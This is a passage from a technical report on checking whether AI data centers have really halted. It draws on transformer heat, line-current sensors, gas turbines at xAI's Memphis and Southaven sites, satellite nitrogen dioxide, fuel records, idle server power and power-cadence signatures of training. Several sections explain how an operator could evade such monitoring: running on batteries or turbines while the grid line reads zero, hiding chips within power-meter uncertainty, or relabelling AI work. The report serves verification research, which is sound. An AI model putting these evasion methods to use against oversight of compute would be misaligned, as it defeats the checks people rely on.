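| 0 MW | 50 kW | 0 kW | 50 kW | 9°C |

A transformer with voltage but no load still runs about 9 degrees warmer than the surrounding air, so an analyst who expected it to go cold could wrongly conclude that the data center was still running. An analyst could just as easily mistake a running data center for a halted one, because the transformer is only 3 degrees warmer at 25 MW than at no load, and sunshine on the tank or a change in the wind could make that much difference. At the 1.3 kW per H100 that Scher and Thiergart estimated, 25 MW could power about 19,000 of them.

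Operators usually install enough transformers to carry the whole site if one fails, so each normally runs well below its maximum load. In the example, a complete halt might cool the oil from 21 degrees above air temperature to 9 degrees above it. The oil temperature would take hours to settle, so the best time to compare images is the following night.

Large transformers also have fans that switch on when the oil or windings get hot. Fans running on a cool night after a claimed halt would be a reason to doubt the claim. Fans that are off are only weak evidence of a halt, because a half-loaded transformer may not need them. The fans are small, so a drone or a photographer at the fence is much more likely than a satellite to see them turning.

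SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the company's thermal image of the Rockdale bitcoin mine shows exactly which substation units are active and under load. A transformer eight metres long and five metres wide would cover about three of the image's pixels. That may be enough to pick out a warm transformer, but a transformer can be warm without carrying any load.

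An open disconnect switch is clearer evidence. Its metal arm swings away from the contact, leaving a gap so that repair crews can see that the circuit is broken. If the switches on every incoming line are open, the substation is drawing no power from the grid. But the arm may be only a few centimetres thick, which makes it hard for satellites to see, and some substations have their switches inside metal enclosures or buildings. A motor can also close the switch again in seconds.

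A longer-lasting way to disconnect a line is to take down the wires between the last tower and the substation. Putting them back would take hours at least. This is close to the unplugging that Scher and Thiergart proposed. A state that wanted to convince a rival that it had halted could remove the wires from several towers in a row, making the gap easier to see from above.

### Measuring current from beside the line

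Energy traders can profit from learning early that a power station has stopped, and its owner may not tell them. Staats's patent for the energy data company Genscape, *Apparatus and method for monitoring power and current flow*, describes a way to detect a shutdown without touching the utility's equipment or entering its land.

The current in a power line creates an alternating magnetic field, which produces a small voltage in a nearby coil of wire. A second sensor picks up the line's electric field, and the timing of the two signals shows which way the power is flowing. Because the line's voltage hardly changes, the current is enough to calculate the power. Each line into a site needs its own magnetic sensor, and adding up the readings gives the site's net supply from the grid. Staats's device could run unattended on a battery and a solar panel and send its readings by mobile phone.

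Staats recommended placing the device within about 200 feet (60 metres) of the line, and preferably within 60 to 100 feet (18 to 30 metres). The range is short because a power line has three sets of wires whose currents peak at different times and always add up to roughly zero. Far from the line, their magnetic fields nearly cancel. For three wires side by side,

Magnetic field ≈ √3 × μ₀ × current × spacing ÷ (2π × distance²)

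where μ₀ is a constant, 4π × 10⁻⁷. For example, delivering 300 MW at 230,000 volts takes about 750 amperes in each wire. If the wires are 6 metres apart, the field 30 metres away is about 1.7 microteslas. That is a thirtieth of the Earth's own field, but it is easy to pick out because it alternates 60 times a second. A kilometre away it is about a thousand times weaker, and other lines and household wiring could drown it out. At the height of a satellite it would be hopelessly faint.

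Staats plotted the device's readings against the utility's own for a line over 24 hours. Traders evidently find such data useful. Infocast's *Genscape (Transmission)*, a company profile, reports over 5,000 monitored lines worldwide, and Yes Energy sells minute-by-minute monitoring of power plants and other grid equipment. However, sales don't establish accuracy the way a published error rate would. One likely source of error is the distance between the wires and the sensor. In the formula, the field depends on the square of that distance, so misjudging it by 5% puts the current off by about 10%. Staats's installers therefore had to survey the positions of the wires and the sensor.

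This matters less for checking a halt, because the analyst can compare readings from the same spot before and after. The distance and spacing stay nearly the same, though the wires sag a little in hot weather. If the field has dropped by 90%, so has the current, unless other lines contribute to the reading. Staats also pointed out that an analyst can tell whether a line carries any current without doing a calculation.

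Access is the bigger problem, because the sensor has to be in the rival's country. It could be several kilometres from the data center, since a line that serves only one site carries almost the same current along its whole length. Installing the sensor without the host's permission is espionage, but with permission it would be a cheap way to monitor a halt, provided both sides could check that nobody had tampered with it. Underground cables are harder to monitor because their conductors lie close together and their fields cancel more completely.

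### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines on the site to help power Colossus, the data center it opened in South Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Even a perfect sensor on the incoming power lines would have missed much of the electricity the data center used.

In the spring of 2025, a legal group campaigning against the turbines at xAI's South Memphis facility arranged a flight over the site with SouthWings, whose volunteer pilots help monitor environmental problems. The photographs showed 35 turbines, nearly double the number previously known, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* (2025). Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, responded that "there are only 15 that are on" and that the others were in storage (CleanTechnica, 2025). The Southern Environmental Law Center reports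 that he got the figure from xAI.

The group and SouthWings flew again days later with a thermal camera and found 33 of the 35 turbines giving off significant heat. Reader Supported News' *How Is Elon Musk Powering His Supercomputer?* puts their combined output at about 420 MW, but that is their capacity. The images can't show how much power each turbine was generating, and a turbine that has recently stopped stays warm for a while. Even so, if the figure of 15 was right that day, the other 18 turbines must have been warm for some other reason. Neither xAI nor the mayor's office responded to requests for comment.

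The mayor was repeating a figure the company had given him. An analyst checking a halt should consider the source, because a national government that announces one may also be repeating what a company told it.

The company removed its unpermitted turbines from the Memphis site only after it obtained a permit for 15 permanent ones, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee. By then it was assembling a larger fleet in Southaven, Mississippi, for its second data center, Colossus 2. Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, flew a thermal drone there in late January 2026 for its investigation *'A different set of rules'* and found 15 of 27 turbines running. Public records showed that 18 had run since at least November, so a single survey would have missed some of the turbines in use.

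Gaffney (2026), in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, reported that by July regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines at Southaven, more than double the number the company had acknowledged. Their combined capacity was about 1,775 MW. The plant is about 1.5 kilometres from the data center and across a state line, so an analyst who looked only around the data halls would have missed it.

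A large gas plant may also be mostly idle. When SynMax flew its drone over the Stargate site in Abilene, it saw ten gas generating units with a total capacity of 360 MW, but exhaust from only one. SynMax described the plant as backup.

### Nitrogen dioxide from the exhaust

Running turbines are easier to spot in thermal images than a cooling yard, because their exhaust leaves at hundreds of degrees. They can also give off more heat than the data center they supply. A turbine plant that turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity releases 600 MW of heat for every 300 MW it sends to the site.

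The exhaust also contains nitrogen dioxide, which absorbs particular wavelengths of sunlight. Satellites can use this absorption to measure how much of the gas is in the air below them, but only in daylight and when there is little cloud. NASA's TEMPO instrument takes hourly measurements over North America, in pixels of about 2 by 4.5 kilometres.

Two studies used TEMPO to observe the Southaven turbines. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) rotated each image so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged the images over two-week periods, and subtracted the pollution pattern from before the turbines arrived. They first detected a plume in December 2025 and estimated that NOx emissions after February 2026 averaged 870 ± 165 kilograms an hour. This estimate includes a correction because the method had underestimated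 emissions by a factor of 1.78 at seven power plants with emission monitors.

Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, calculated only 216 kilograms an hour for April to July, using the turbines' specifications and operating hours rather than the satellite data. The periods differ slightly, but not enough to explain a fourfold gap. The satellite estimate may still include some of Memphis's pollution, or the turbines may burn less cleanly than their specifications suggest. A gap this large makes nitrogen dioxide too unreliable for estimating a site's megawatts.

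Satellite measurement of nitrogen dioxide is more useful for telling whether a large, dirty plant is running. Qiang and colleagues also compared TEMPO measurements from April to July 2026 with the same days and hours in the previous two years, and found that nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometres of the turbines had risen by about half. In data from a second satellite instrument, the increase was the most unusual among 656 urban locations in the United States. The increase grew as turbines arrived, and it extended downwind. An older power plant nearby could have caused it only by emitting about 65 times what it reported.

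This method detects only large emissions and needs months of data. Using four months of data, Qiang and colleagues put the detection limit at about 100 kilograms an hour. At their estimated emission rates, that corresponds to about 220 MW from turbines without selective catalytic reduction, a treatment that removes most nitrogen oxides from exhaust, or about 2,500 MW from turbines with it. They saw no clear increase at Abilene, where the turbines have this treatment. Gauld and colleagues likewise concluded that they could not have detected the permanent plant planned for Southaven if it kept to its permit.

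About three quarters of the spring increase came from periods of light wind, which made up only 37% of the observations. Two windy weeks after a claimed halt could therefore look like a shutdown even if the data center were still running.

Both studies covered a plant starting up, and Southaven may soon provide a test of how well the method detects one stopping. Most of the turbines without the treatment have to shut down between March and July 2027, and Qiang and colleagues expect nitrogen dioxide to fall clearly once they do. But Colossus 2 could by then be running on the cleaner permanent plant, in which case the pollution would largely disappear while the computing continued.

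### Following the fuel

Fuel records can be more precise. The Southaven turbines burn natural gas from a pipeline whose operator publishes the amount scheduled for delivery each day. Qiang and colleagues used those figures to check their emissions estimate. They also found that the site's contracted pipeline capacity increased on May 7, 2026, in the same month that the fleet reached 1,500 MW.

An analyst could use the same records to check a halt. At the fuel use that Qiang and colleagues assumed for several of the turbine models, generating 300 MW takes about 81,000 million British thermal units of gas a day. If deliveries on that scale stopped, the turbines would have to stop unless they had another source of fuel. Continued deliveries would probably mean that something was still burning the gas. However, scheduled amounts can differ from what a customer takes, and a rival state may have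 no comparable public records.

Diesel generators are easier to detect because their fuel usually comes by road. A generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours from each litre, so running a 300 MW site for a day would take about 1.8 million litres, or 60 truckloads of 30,000 litres each. On-site tanks could delay the deliveries for a day or two, but an operator could hardly hide that much traffic for a month.

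### Adding up the site's power

A simple balance combines these sources:

Facility power = grid import + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging

Grid import is negative when the site sends power out to the grid. The table applies the balance to an imaginary site that normally draws 300 MW and needs 5 MW for lights, pumps and security when its computers are off. A negative number in the battery column would mean the batteries were charging.

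| Situation | Grid import | On-site generation | Batteries | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 300 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW | 300 MW |
| Computers off | 5 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW | 5 MW |
| Disconnected from the grid, turbines starting | 0 MW | 100 MW | 200 MW | 300 MW |
| Disconnected from the grid, turbines at full output | 0 MW | 300 MW | 0 MW | 300 MW |
| Computers off, turbines selling power | −295 MW | 300 MW | 0 MW | 5 MW |

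When the site disconnects from the grid, its batteries carry part of the load until the turbines reach full output. The computers keep running, even though a sensor on the power line reads zero. In the last row, the turbines are hot and polluting, but the site has stopped computing and is selling nearly all their electricity. An analyst who checked only the grid connection or only the turbines would misjudge one of these cases.

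Many data centers could disconnect from the grid and keep running without a gas plant. Epoch AI notes that operators often install enough backup generators to cover a site's peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity. The Virginia data centers that dropped off the grid in 2024 ran on batteries and generators for hours.

Batteries are the hardest part of the balance to observe because they have no exhaust and give off little heat. A 600 megawatt-hour battery could supply the 300 MW site for two hours before recharging. Over a week, batteries can supply no more energy than they held at the start plus what they take in, so an analyst can largely ignore them in weekly averages.

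Uncertainty about the generators' output is harder to remove. Qiang and colleagues had the operator's record of how many hours each turbine ran in June, but not of its power output, so they tried values from 60% to 100% of capacity. For running turbines with 300 MW of capacity, this gives a range of 180 to 300 MW, even if grid import is known to be exactly zero.

The balance is most useful when every source is close to zero. If the power lines carry no current, the generators are cold, no fuel is arriving and the batteries have had several days to run down, the site can't be computing on a large scale. This holds only if the analyst has found every source, including any power plant a kilometre or two away.

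## Telling a site that is off from one that is idle or computing

Even when an analyst has added up a site's power sources and knows roughly how many megawatts it draws, it is hard to tell whether the site is idle or still running some AI. Idle AI servers use about a fifth of their full power, so a large site that has stopped all AI work but left its servers on can draw more than one that has shut down most of its halls but still runs AI in the rest.

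### How much power idle servers use

An idle chip still draws power because its transistors leak current and its memory needs refreshing. The server around it also keeps running its fans, network cards and ordinary processors. Manufacturers rarely publish idle power, as *Measured from the feed* (2026) notes, so most figures come from people who have measured servers themselves.

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a server with eight H100 chips at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives that server's idle power. The hardware review site ServeTheHome measured a server with eight of the newer B200 chips. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) covers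 the four H100s and two processors in a smaller server, but not its fans or other parts. AI sites also need ordinary servers to store and prepare data, and *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing* (2026) reports measurements of two such machines.

| Machine | Idle | Full load | Idle as a share of full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 1.8 kW | 8.4 kW | 21% |
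| Server with eight B200s | 2.9 kW | 12.5 kW | 23% |
| Four H100s and two processors only | 0.42 kW | 3.52 kW (rated) | 12% |
| Ordinary Intel server | 0.25 kW | 0.46 kW | 55% |
| Ordinary AMD server | 0.20 kW | 0.31 kW | 66% |

The third row is low because it leaves out much of the server. ServeTheHome found that each idle B200 draws about 140 W, so the eight chips account for only 1.1 kW of the idle server's 2.9 kW. Figures also differ for the same type of chip. *Measured from the feed* uses 59 W for an idle H100, while Vercellino and colleagues measured 72.5 W.

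Idle power also depends on whether a program is loaded. For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of 756 chips in a university cluster every second for a month. An L40S, a smaller Nvidia chip, drew about 35 W when empty and about 110 W when a program was loaded but had nothing to do. In a controlled test, the power was still high after about 34 minutes. All six types of chip in the study, including the B200, drew more idle power with a program loaded.

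A site that stops answering requests but keeps its models in memory, ready to resume almost at once, should therefore draw more power than one that has unloaded them. But low idle power would not show that the memory was empty, because a loaded L40S also fell to 35 W when Lei and colleagues reduced its clock speeds to save energy.

### A 100 MW site in five conditions

A site whose IT equipment draws 100 MW at full load might use 80 MW for AI servers and 20 MW for network equipment, storage and ordinary servers. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) gives a split close to this for a Meta data center. If the AI servers idle at 22% of full power and everything else at 60%, the site's idle IT power is about 30 MW. If the operator turns off most of the non-AI equipment, it is closer to 20 MW.

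As in the earlier PUE example, cooling and other overheads take 20 MW at full load and about 10 MW when IT power is 20 MW. With the computers off, lights, pumps and security take 2 MW. In the second row of the table, the operator has shut down whole halls and their cooling, so the PUE stays at 1.2. The last column allows for the chance that an analyst's estimate could be up to 20% too high or too low.

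| State of the site | IT power | Facility power | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 MW | 2 MW | 1.6–2.4 MW |
| One-eighth of servers busy, the rest off | 12.5 MW | 15 MW | 12–18 MW |
| All servers idle | 20–30 MW | 30–41 MW | 24–50 MW |
| One-eighth of servers busy, the rest idle | 30–39 MW | 41–51 MW | 33–61 MW |
| All servers busy | 100 MW | 120 MW | 96–144 MW |

An estimate of 40 MW fits both a site where nothing is running and one where an eighth of the servers are working. A better power meter would not fully solve this, because the analyst does not know exactly how much the site draws when idle. Even without the 20% error, the two ranges meet at 41 MW. If the site was ever idle before the announcement, for instance during maintenance, the baseline might show its idle draw.

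If the busy servers in the second row are running AI, that site is violating its commitment to stop AI workloads while drawing 15 MW. The fully idle site in the third row is complying, even though it draws 30 MW or more.

A simulation by Vercellino and colleagues gives similar proportions. They combined measured power profiles with records of when people submit jobs to model a data center with servers rated at 10 MW in total. When a fifth of its servers were busy on average, the site drew 2.4 MW, about a third of the 7.3 MW it drew at its busiest.

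The servers' rated power, like a site's cooling capacity, can be well above the normal load. Even with every server occupied, the simulated site never drew more than about 73% of its servers' rated power. A second simulated site, which only answered requests, peaked at 80%. An analyst who expected 100% might mistake normal operation for a partial halt.

Server power also depends on the kind of job. In the data that Newkirk and colleagues analysed, eight-chip servers averaged from 4.6 to 7.8 kW during training, depending on the job. The lowest figure came from an image-recognition job that processed its data in small batches, which probably left the chips waiting for memory. A site that switched from the most demanding of these jobs to the least would cut its server power by about 40% without turning anything off.

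An AI service with few customers can also look nearly idle. Lei and colleagues used their own chips to replay public records of requests to AI services. Depending on the service, the chips had a model loaded but were waiting for the next request between 14% and 76% of the time.

### From leftover power to a number of chips

An analyst who cannot tell whether a site is idle can still estimate how much AI its power would support. Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.74 to cover the other parts of an AI server, such as processors and memory, and the site's other IT equipment. It derived the factor from specifications for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 B200 chips. Turned into a limit on active chips, the calculation is

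Active chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

For example, a site that draws 15 MW at a PUE of 1.2 has 12.5 MW of IT power. If each chip uses 1.2 kW, the total IT power per chip is about 2.09 kW. The site could then run about 6,000 chips at full power. The whole 100 MW site would have about 48,000 chips.

The factor can be checked against Meta's data center, where Ardestani and colleagues report about 83,000 chips on a power budget of 150 MW. Each chip can draw up to 1.2 kW, but Meta limited it to 960 W, and later to 1,020 W. At 1,020 W the formula gives about 84,500 chips, which is within 2% of the reported number. At 1.2 kW it gives only 72,000.

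The factor works well here, but a chip count based on full power is not a true maximum, because a company can run more chips at lower power. Meta's simulations suggested that reducing a chip's power from 1,200 to 1,000 W would lower its performance by only 5%. Installing more chips with the saved power would let the whole cluster do 9% more work on the same electricity.

Chips draw far less than their power limit on some jobs. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, found that Nvidia's B300 drew only 36 to 53% of its 1,100 W limit on certain image-processing jobs, but 95 to 97% on another. At half power per chip, 12.5 MW could keep nearly twice as many chips busy, provided the rest of each server also used less power.

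The result also depends on the PUE. An analyst looking for an upper limit should use the lowest plausible value, since that leaves the most power for computing. At a PUE of 1.09 rather than 1.2, the 15 MW site has 13.8 MW of IT power and could run about 6,600 chips. If the site draws 20% more power than estimated, the number rises to about 7,900.

Six thousand chips are far more than an operator needs to run one large model. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* recommends serving today's largest models on groups of 72 linked chips, and the 15 MW site could run 83 such groups. NVIDIA sells these groups, so it has an interest in recommending them, but the number is useful for scale.

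Newer racks use more power, so a site can run fewer of them, but it won't necessarily do less computing. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) puts a 72-chip rack at 120 kW with B200s, 135 kW with B300s and an estimated 220 kW with Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. If 12% of the site's 12.5 MW goes to other IT equipment, the rest could power about 90, 80 or 50 of these racks, respectively.

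Smaller models need much less power. Vercellino and colleagues ran a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) on one server with four H100s. In their simulation of a site that answers requests, 0.26 MW of IT power was enough to handle about 300 million requests a day. A public service of that substantial size would use about an eighth as much power as the lights, pumps and security at the 100 MW site use when its computers are off.

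Leftover power is more informative about whether a site could train a leading model. A training run that would take all 48,000 chips three months would take 6,000 chips about two years, if the work divides evenly. A site held to 15 MW could still train smaller models or adjust existing ones, but its operator would fall well behind a rival using a whole site.

An analyst can therefore use a site's power draw to set an upper limit on its AI workloads, but can rule them out entirely only when the site draws almost no power. One group of 72 chips needs about 150 kW of IT power. To rule out even one such group, an analyst would have to account for the site's electricity use to within roughly a thousandth of its normal 120 MW.

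### What a perfect power meter would miss

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested whether a good enough power meter inside a data center could detect hidden computing on a single chip. In their scenario, an operator declares a certain amount of computing and may secretly do more. An inspector has a meter that cannot be fooled and can confirm that the declared work ran. The inspector wants to know how much extra computing the meter could miss.

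Their model of a chip's power is simple:

Power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. The overhead includes idle power and anything else that doesn't depend on the amount of computing. The inspector can't work out the number of operations from the power alone, because the energy per operation and the overhead both vary, and the operator controls them.

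The energy per operation depends mostly on how many bits the chip uses for each number. It also depends on the numbers themselves, since multiplying by zero switches fewer transistors. Kimpson and colleagues measured 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use on an Nvidia A100, a chip released in 2020. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold difference. Changing the number format alone changed the energy by a factor of 13.5, and changing the data changed it by a factor of about 1.9.

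The chip's idle power also varied, from 62.9 W before any program had started to 96.2 W just after heavy work. The researchers added a 5% allowance for meter error at each end, which made the range 41.2 W wide.

An operator can exploit these ranges. The inspector has to accept any total that honest work could have produced, including honest work at the highest energy per operation and the highest overhead. If the declared work really ran at the low end of both ranges, the difference is available for hidden work:

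Hidden operations ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × declared operations + overhead range) ÷ r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and the overhead range is in joules over the whole period.

Kimpson and colleagues divide the hidden operations by the number the chip could perform in the same period at its top speed for the declared format. They call the largest possible result β. A β of 0.5 means that the meter could miss half of the chip's declared capacity. If h is the share of that capacity the declared work uses, β is the smaller of two limits:

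Energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔP₀ ÷ (r_hidden × F)

Time limit = (1 − h) × γ

ΔP₀ is the range of the overhead in watts, and F is the chip's top speed in the declared format. γ is the top speed for hidden work divided by the top speed for declared work. The time limit applies because hidden work can run only when the chip is not doing declared work.

For declared work in a 16-bit format, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The cheapest hidden work used 8-bit numbers and cost 0.51 picojoules per operation. To measure this, the researchers added increasing amounts of 8-bit work to a fixed ten-second period and recorded how much the total energy rose. An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and twice as many 8-bit ones, so γ is 2. The limits become

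Energy limit = 2.14h + 0.26

Time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

As h rises, the first limit rises and the second falls. They cross at h = 0.42, where β is 1.16. In the worst case, even a perfect meter could miss more operations than the chip could have done running only the declared format. β can exceed 1 because the hidden 8-bit operations run twice as fast as operations in the declared format.

This is an upper limit that perhaps no real program could reach. To find out how much an operator could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy. One job did only the declared work, while the other did the same declared work with less energy and used the energy saved for hidden work. The hidden work came to as much as 0.41 of the chip's declared capacity, so the true worst case for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16.

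More information would narrow the range considerably. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the inspector also knows or assumes | β in the worst case |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The inspector reruns the declared work to measure its energy, at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as running part of a real language model | 0.071 |
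| The chip had a program loaded the whole time | 0.059 |

The result in the second row is hard to achieve because inspectors have no practical way yet to confirm a chip's clock speed. Without that confirmation, rerunning the work leaves β at about 1. The third row is based on tests of just two configurations of a language model. Kimpson and colleagues present 0.059 as the figure all these conditions would achieve together, not as a general limit.

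They also measured energy with the A100's own sensor and did not extend the formula to a whole facility. A meter on a site's supply would also record cooling and conversion losses, which would widen the overhead range. An observer outside the site would have even less precise figures.

### When the declared work is zero

A claimed halt is a special case because the operator declares no work. Kimpson and colleagues note that an idle machine offers almost no cover for hidden computing, but they do not calculate a figure for a full halt. The rest of this argument is an inference from their formula.

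With h = 0, the first part of the energy limit disappears:

β = ΔP₀ ÷ (r_hidden × F) = 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26

This is less than a quarter of the worst case for a chip that is allowed to do some work. The operator can no longer hide anything in the uncertainty about how much energy declared operations use. The inspector also doesn't have to confirm that the declared work ran, or rerun it at the right clock speed.

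The difference is larger if the hidden work has to be useful. The figure of 0.51 picojoules came from multiplying zeros, which is not useful work. The more efficient of the two language-model configurations used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. At that energy use, β for a declared halt falls to about 0.05, compared with about 0.40 in the worst case for a declared reduction.

So a complete halt should be easier to check than a promise to compute less. Without the language-model condition, the formula's worst case is a chip declared to be 42% busy, and a state might choose a figure like that for a partial halt.

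Even 0.05 is a lot of computing at a large site. If the same ratio held for newer chips, which is untested, an operator who claimed that a 48,000-chip site was idle could hide the work of about 2,500 chips. Similarly, the site in the earlier table could have an idle IT power anywhere from 20 to 30 MW, and that 10 MW range is just enough to hide an eighth of the servers going from idle to full load.

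Turning the servers off removes most of this uncertainty, because the operator can no longer attribute any power use to idle machines. At the 100 MW site, an observer would expect to see about 2 MW rather than 30 to 41 MW. The observer would still be unsure what that 2 MW was for, but would easily notice if a single hall resumed computing.

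## Telling AI inference from training and from other computing

An operator who has promised to stop all AI work may leave the servers running and say they now do something else, such as weather forecasting. Total power use can't show whether that is true, so an observer has to find out what kind of computing is using the electricity.

Power readings taken several times a second could probably reveal the training of a large model, which makes thousands of chips speed up and slow down together about once a second. The effect should be strong enough to show in the power draw of a whole site. Inference has no such shared rhythm. Researchers have recognised inference with a probe on one chip's power cable, but nobody has published a way to recognise it from outside a data center.

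### What snapshots and hourly figures leave out

A satellite image records a single moment, so it can't show whether a site's power was rising, falling or steady. An hourly load figure is an average, so it doesn't show changes within the hour, when a training run's power may rise and fall 3,600 times.

As an illustration, suppose a site trains a model and draws 100 MW for 65% of each second and 70 MW for the rest. Its hourly average is

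0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 70 = 89.5 MW

Mughees and colleagues note that training looks like a large, fairly constant industrial load at hourly resolution, because a run can keep thousands of chips busy for days or months. An hourly average of 89.5 MW could come from training, from chemistry simulations drawing a constant 89.5 MW, or from a chatbot service whose power varied between 85 and 94 MW with customer requests but averaged 89.5 MW over the hour.

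Hourly power data over several weeks can show whether a site uses more power by day than by night, or on weekdays than at weekends. Such a pattern is a clue that the site is running inference, though a weaker one than it seems. More specific clues appear only in measurements taken much more frequently.

### The iteration cadence of training

During training, each chip works on its own share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results. In the usual, synchronous form of training, no chip can start the next round until this exchange is finished, so the chips' arithmetic units are idle some of the time. Power draw is high during the calculation and falls during the exchange. This regular cycle is called the iteration cadence.

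Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, recorded chip power ten times a second while training three language models. Each training iteration for RoBERTa took about a second. Power dipped slightly halfway through the iteration and fell to 75% of the chips' rated maximum at the end. It fell to 50% for GPT-NeoX and to about 20%, the chips' idle level, for Flan-T5.

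The same study reported that in a large cloud provider's working training clusters, power use changed by as much as 37.5% of provisioned capacity within two seconds. The largest change in its working inference clusters was 9%. These figures are a few years old and come from one company's rows of servers, so an analyst shouldn't treat them as thresholds for a whole site today. The reason for the difference still applies, however, because it comes from how the chips coordinate.

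When machines change their power together, their swings add up in full. When they change at random, most of the swings cancel:

Combined swing of synchronised machines = number of machines × swing of one

Combined swing of independent machines ≈ √(number of machines) × swing of one

If the power draw of each of 10,000 servers varies by 1 kW, the total varies by 10 MW when the servers are synchronised, as in training, but by only about 0.1 MW when they vary independently. Training is therefore the easiest kind of AI work to recognise from a distance, provided the meter samples fast enough to record the swings.

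Not every training job's power draw rises and falls in a regular one-second cycle. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 16 servers, power ranged from about 12 to 48 kW, and the widest swings came when the program paused training to produce test images. Saving a copy of the model to storage can also leave many of the chips idle. These interruptions are less regular than the training iterations and may be minutes apart.

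### Inference, bitcoin mining and scientific computing

A chip answering a request first reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer in small pieces called tokens, and spends much of that time fetching data from memory. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts chip power at 80 to 90% of the rated maximum during the first stage and 40 to 60% during the second. One chip usually handles several requests together, so the stages overlap and its power falls somewhere between these two levels.

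A single server's power jumps when requests arrive and drops as they finish. Requests reach different servers at different times, so a jump on one often coincides with a drop on another. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a data hall of 240 servers, using measured server power and a one-day record of coding requests from Microsoft. The coefficient of variation of power, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, fell from 0.583 for one server to 0.127 for the site. If the servers had been independent, it would have fallen to about 0.04 under the square-root rule. The daily rise and fall in demand, which all the servers share, probably explains most of the remaining variation.

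The short-term pattern also depends on software settings that are independent of customers' requests. In three trials reported in *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026), processing prompts in smaller chunks made one server's power ramps about 35% gentler. A template of normal inference based on one company's servers might therefore fit another company's badly, even if both used the same chips and model.

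Bitcoin mining should draw steadier power than either kind of AI work, because each machine repeats the same sort of calculation with different inputs and doesn't have to wait for the others. Its power can stay level for hours, then drop suddenly when the owner decides electricity is too expensive. A sharp cut during a price spike is better evidence of mining than the level power before it, because other computing can be just as steady.

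A hall running batch inference might look much like a hall of cryptocurrency-mining machines. In batch inference, an operator gives the model a large amount of work that no customer is waiting for, such as summarising a million documents. When Vercellino and colleagues gave a four-chip server several hundred prompts at once, power rose quickly and levelled off at about 2.8 kW. Their tests lasted less than a minute and a half, but an operator could feed in new batches continuously.

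Scientific computing varies too much to have its own signature. A weather model divides the atmosphere among many processors, which exchange results after each time step, so its power use may rise and fall regularly, as in training. Drug screening can consist of thousands of calculations that start and finish independently, so their combined power use would look more like that of inference.

Power readings can identify scientific programs under favourable conditions. In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues (2021) measured an IBM server's power at the wall socket 200 times a second while it ran a standard set of test programs. Their software identified the programs with a score of 98% for one version of the set and 85% for another, on a measure that combines missed and mistaken identifications. They set out to reproduce earlier work by Copos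 and Peisert, which used the power draw of a whole rack to look for unwanted jobs such as currency mining. In that earlier work, 97% of the identifications were right (precision), and the method found 95% of what it should have found (recall).

These scores measure how well the software could identify programs from a list it had been trained on. Köhler and colleagues also ran only one program at a time and minimized other activity on the server. A rival's data center would run many jobs at once, and an outside observer would have no labelled recordings of them.

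### Does inference still slow down at night?

People send more requests when they are awake, so a daily rhythm is the obvious sign of inference to look for in slower data. If a site's power use rose every morning and fell every night before a halt, and kept doing so afterward, an analyst would have some reason to suspect that the site was still serving customers.

Requests to AI models still follow daily and weekly cycles. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests made to one AI platform between April 2025 and April 2026. The cycles lasted all year, although the mix of models and the length of requests changed a good deal. Traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings, in Universal Time, and lower overnight and at weekends.

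Power use may follow requests only loosely. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a platform with more than 10,000 chips that runs AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and can start work without a person asking. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but chip power stayed at 80%.

Agents can't have replaced most of the human demand missing at night, because the total number of requests still fell by more than four fifths. Automatic triggers started 35.8% of the tasks, spread fairly evenly over the day, but these tasks were smaller on average.

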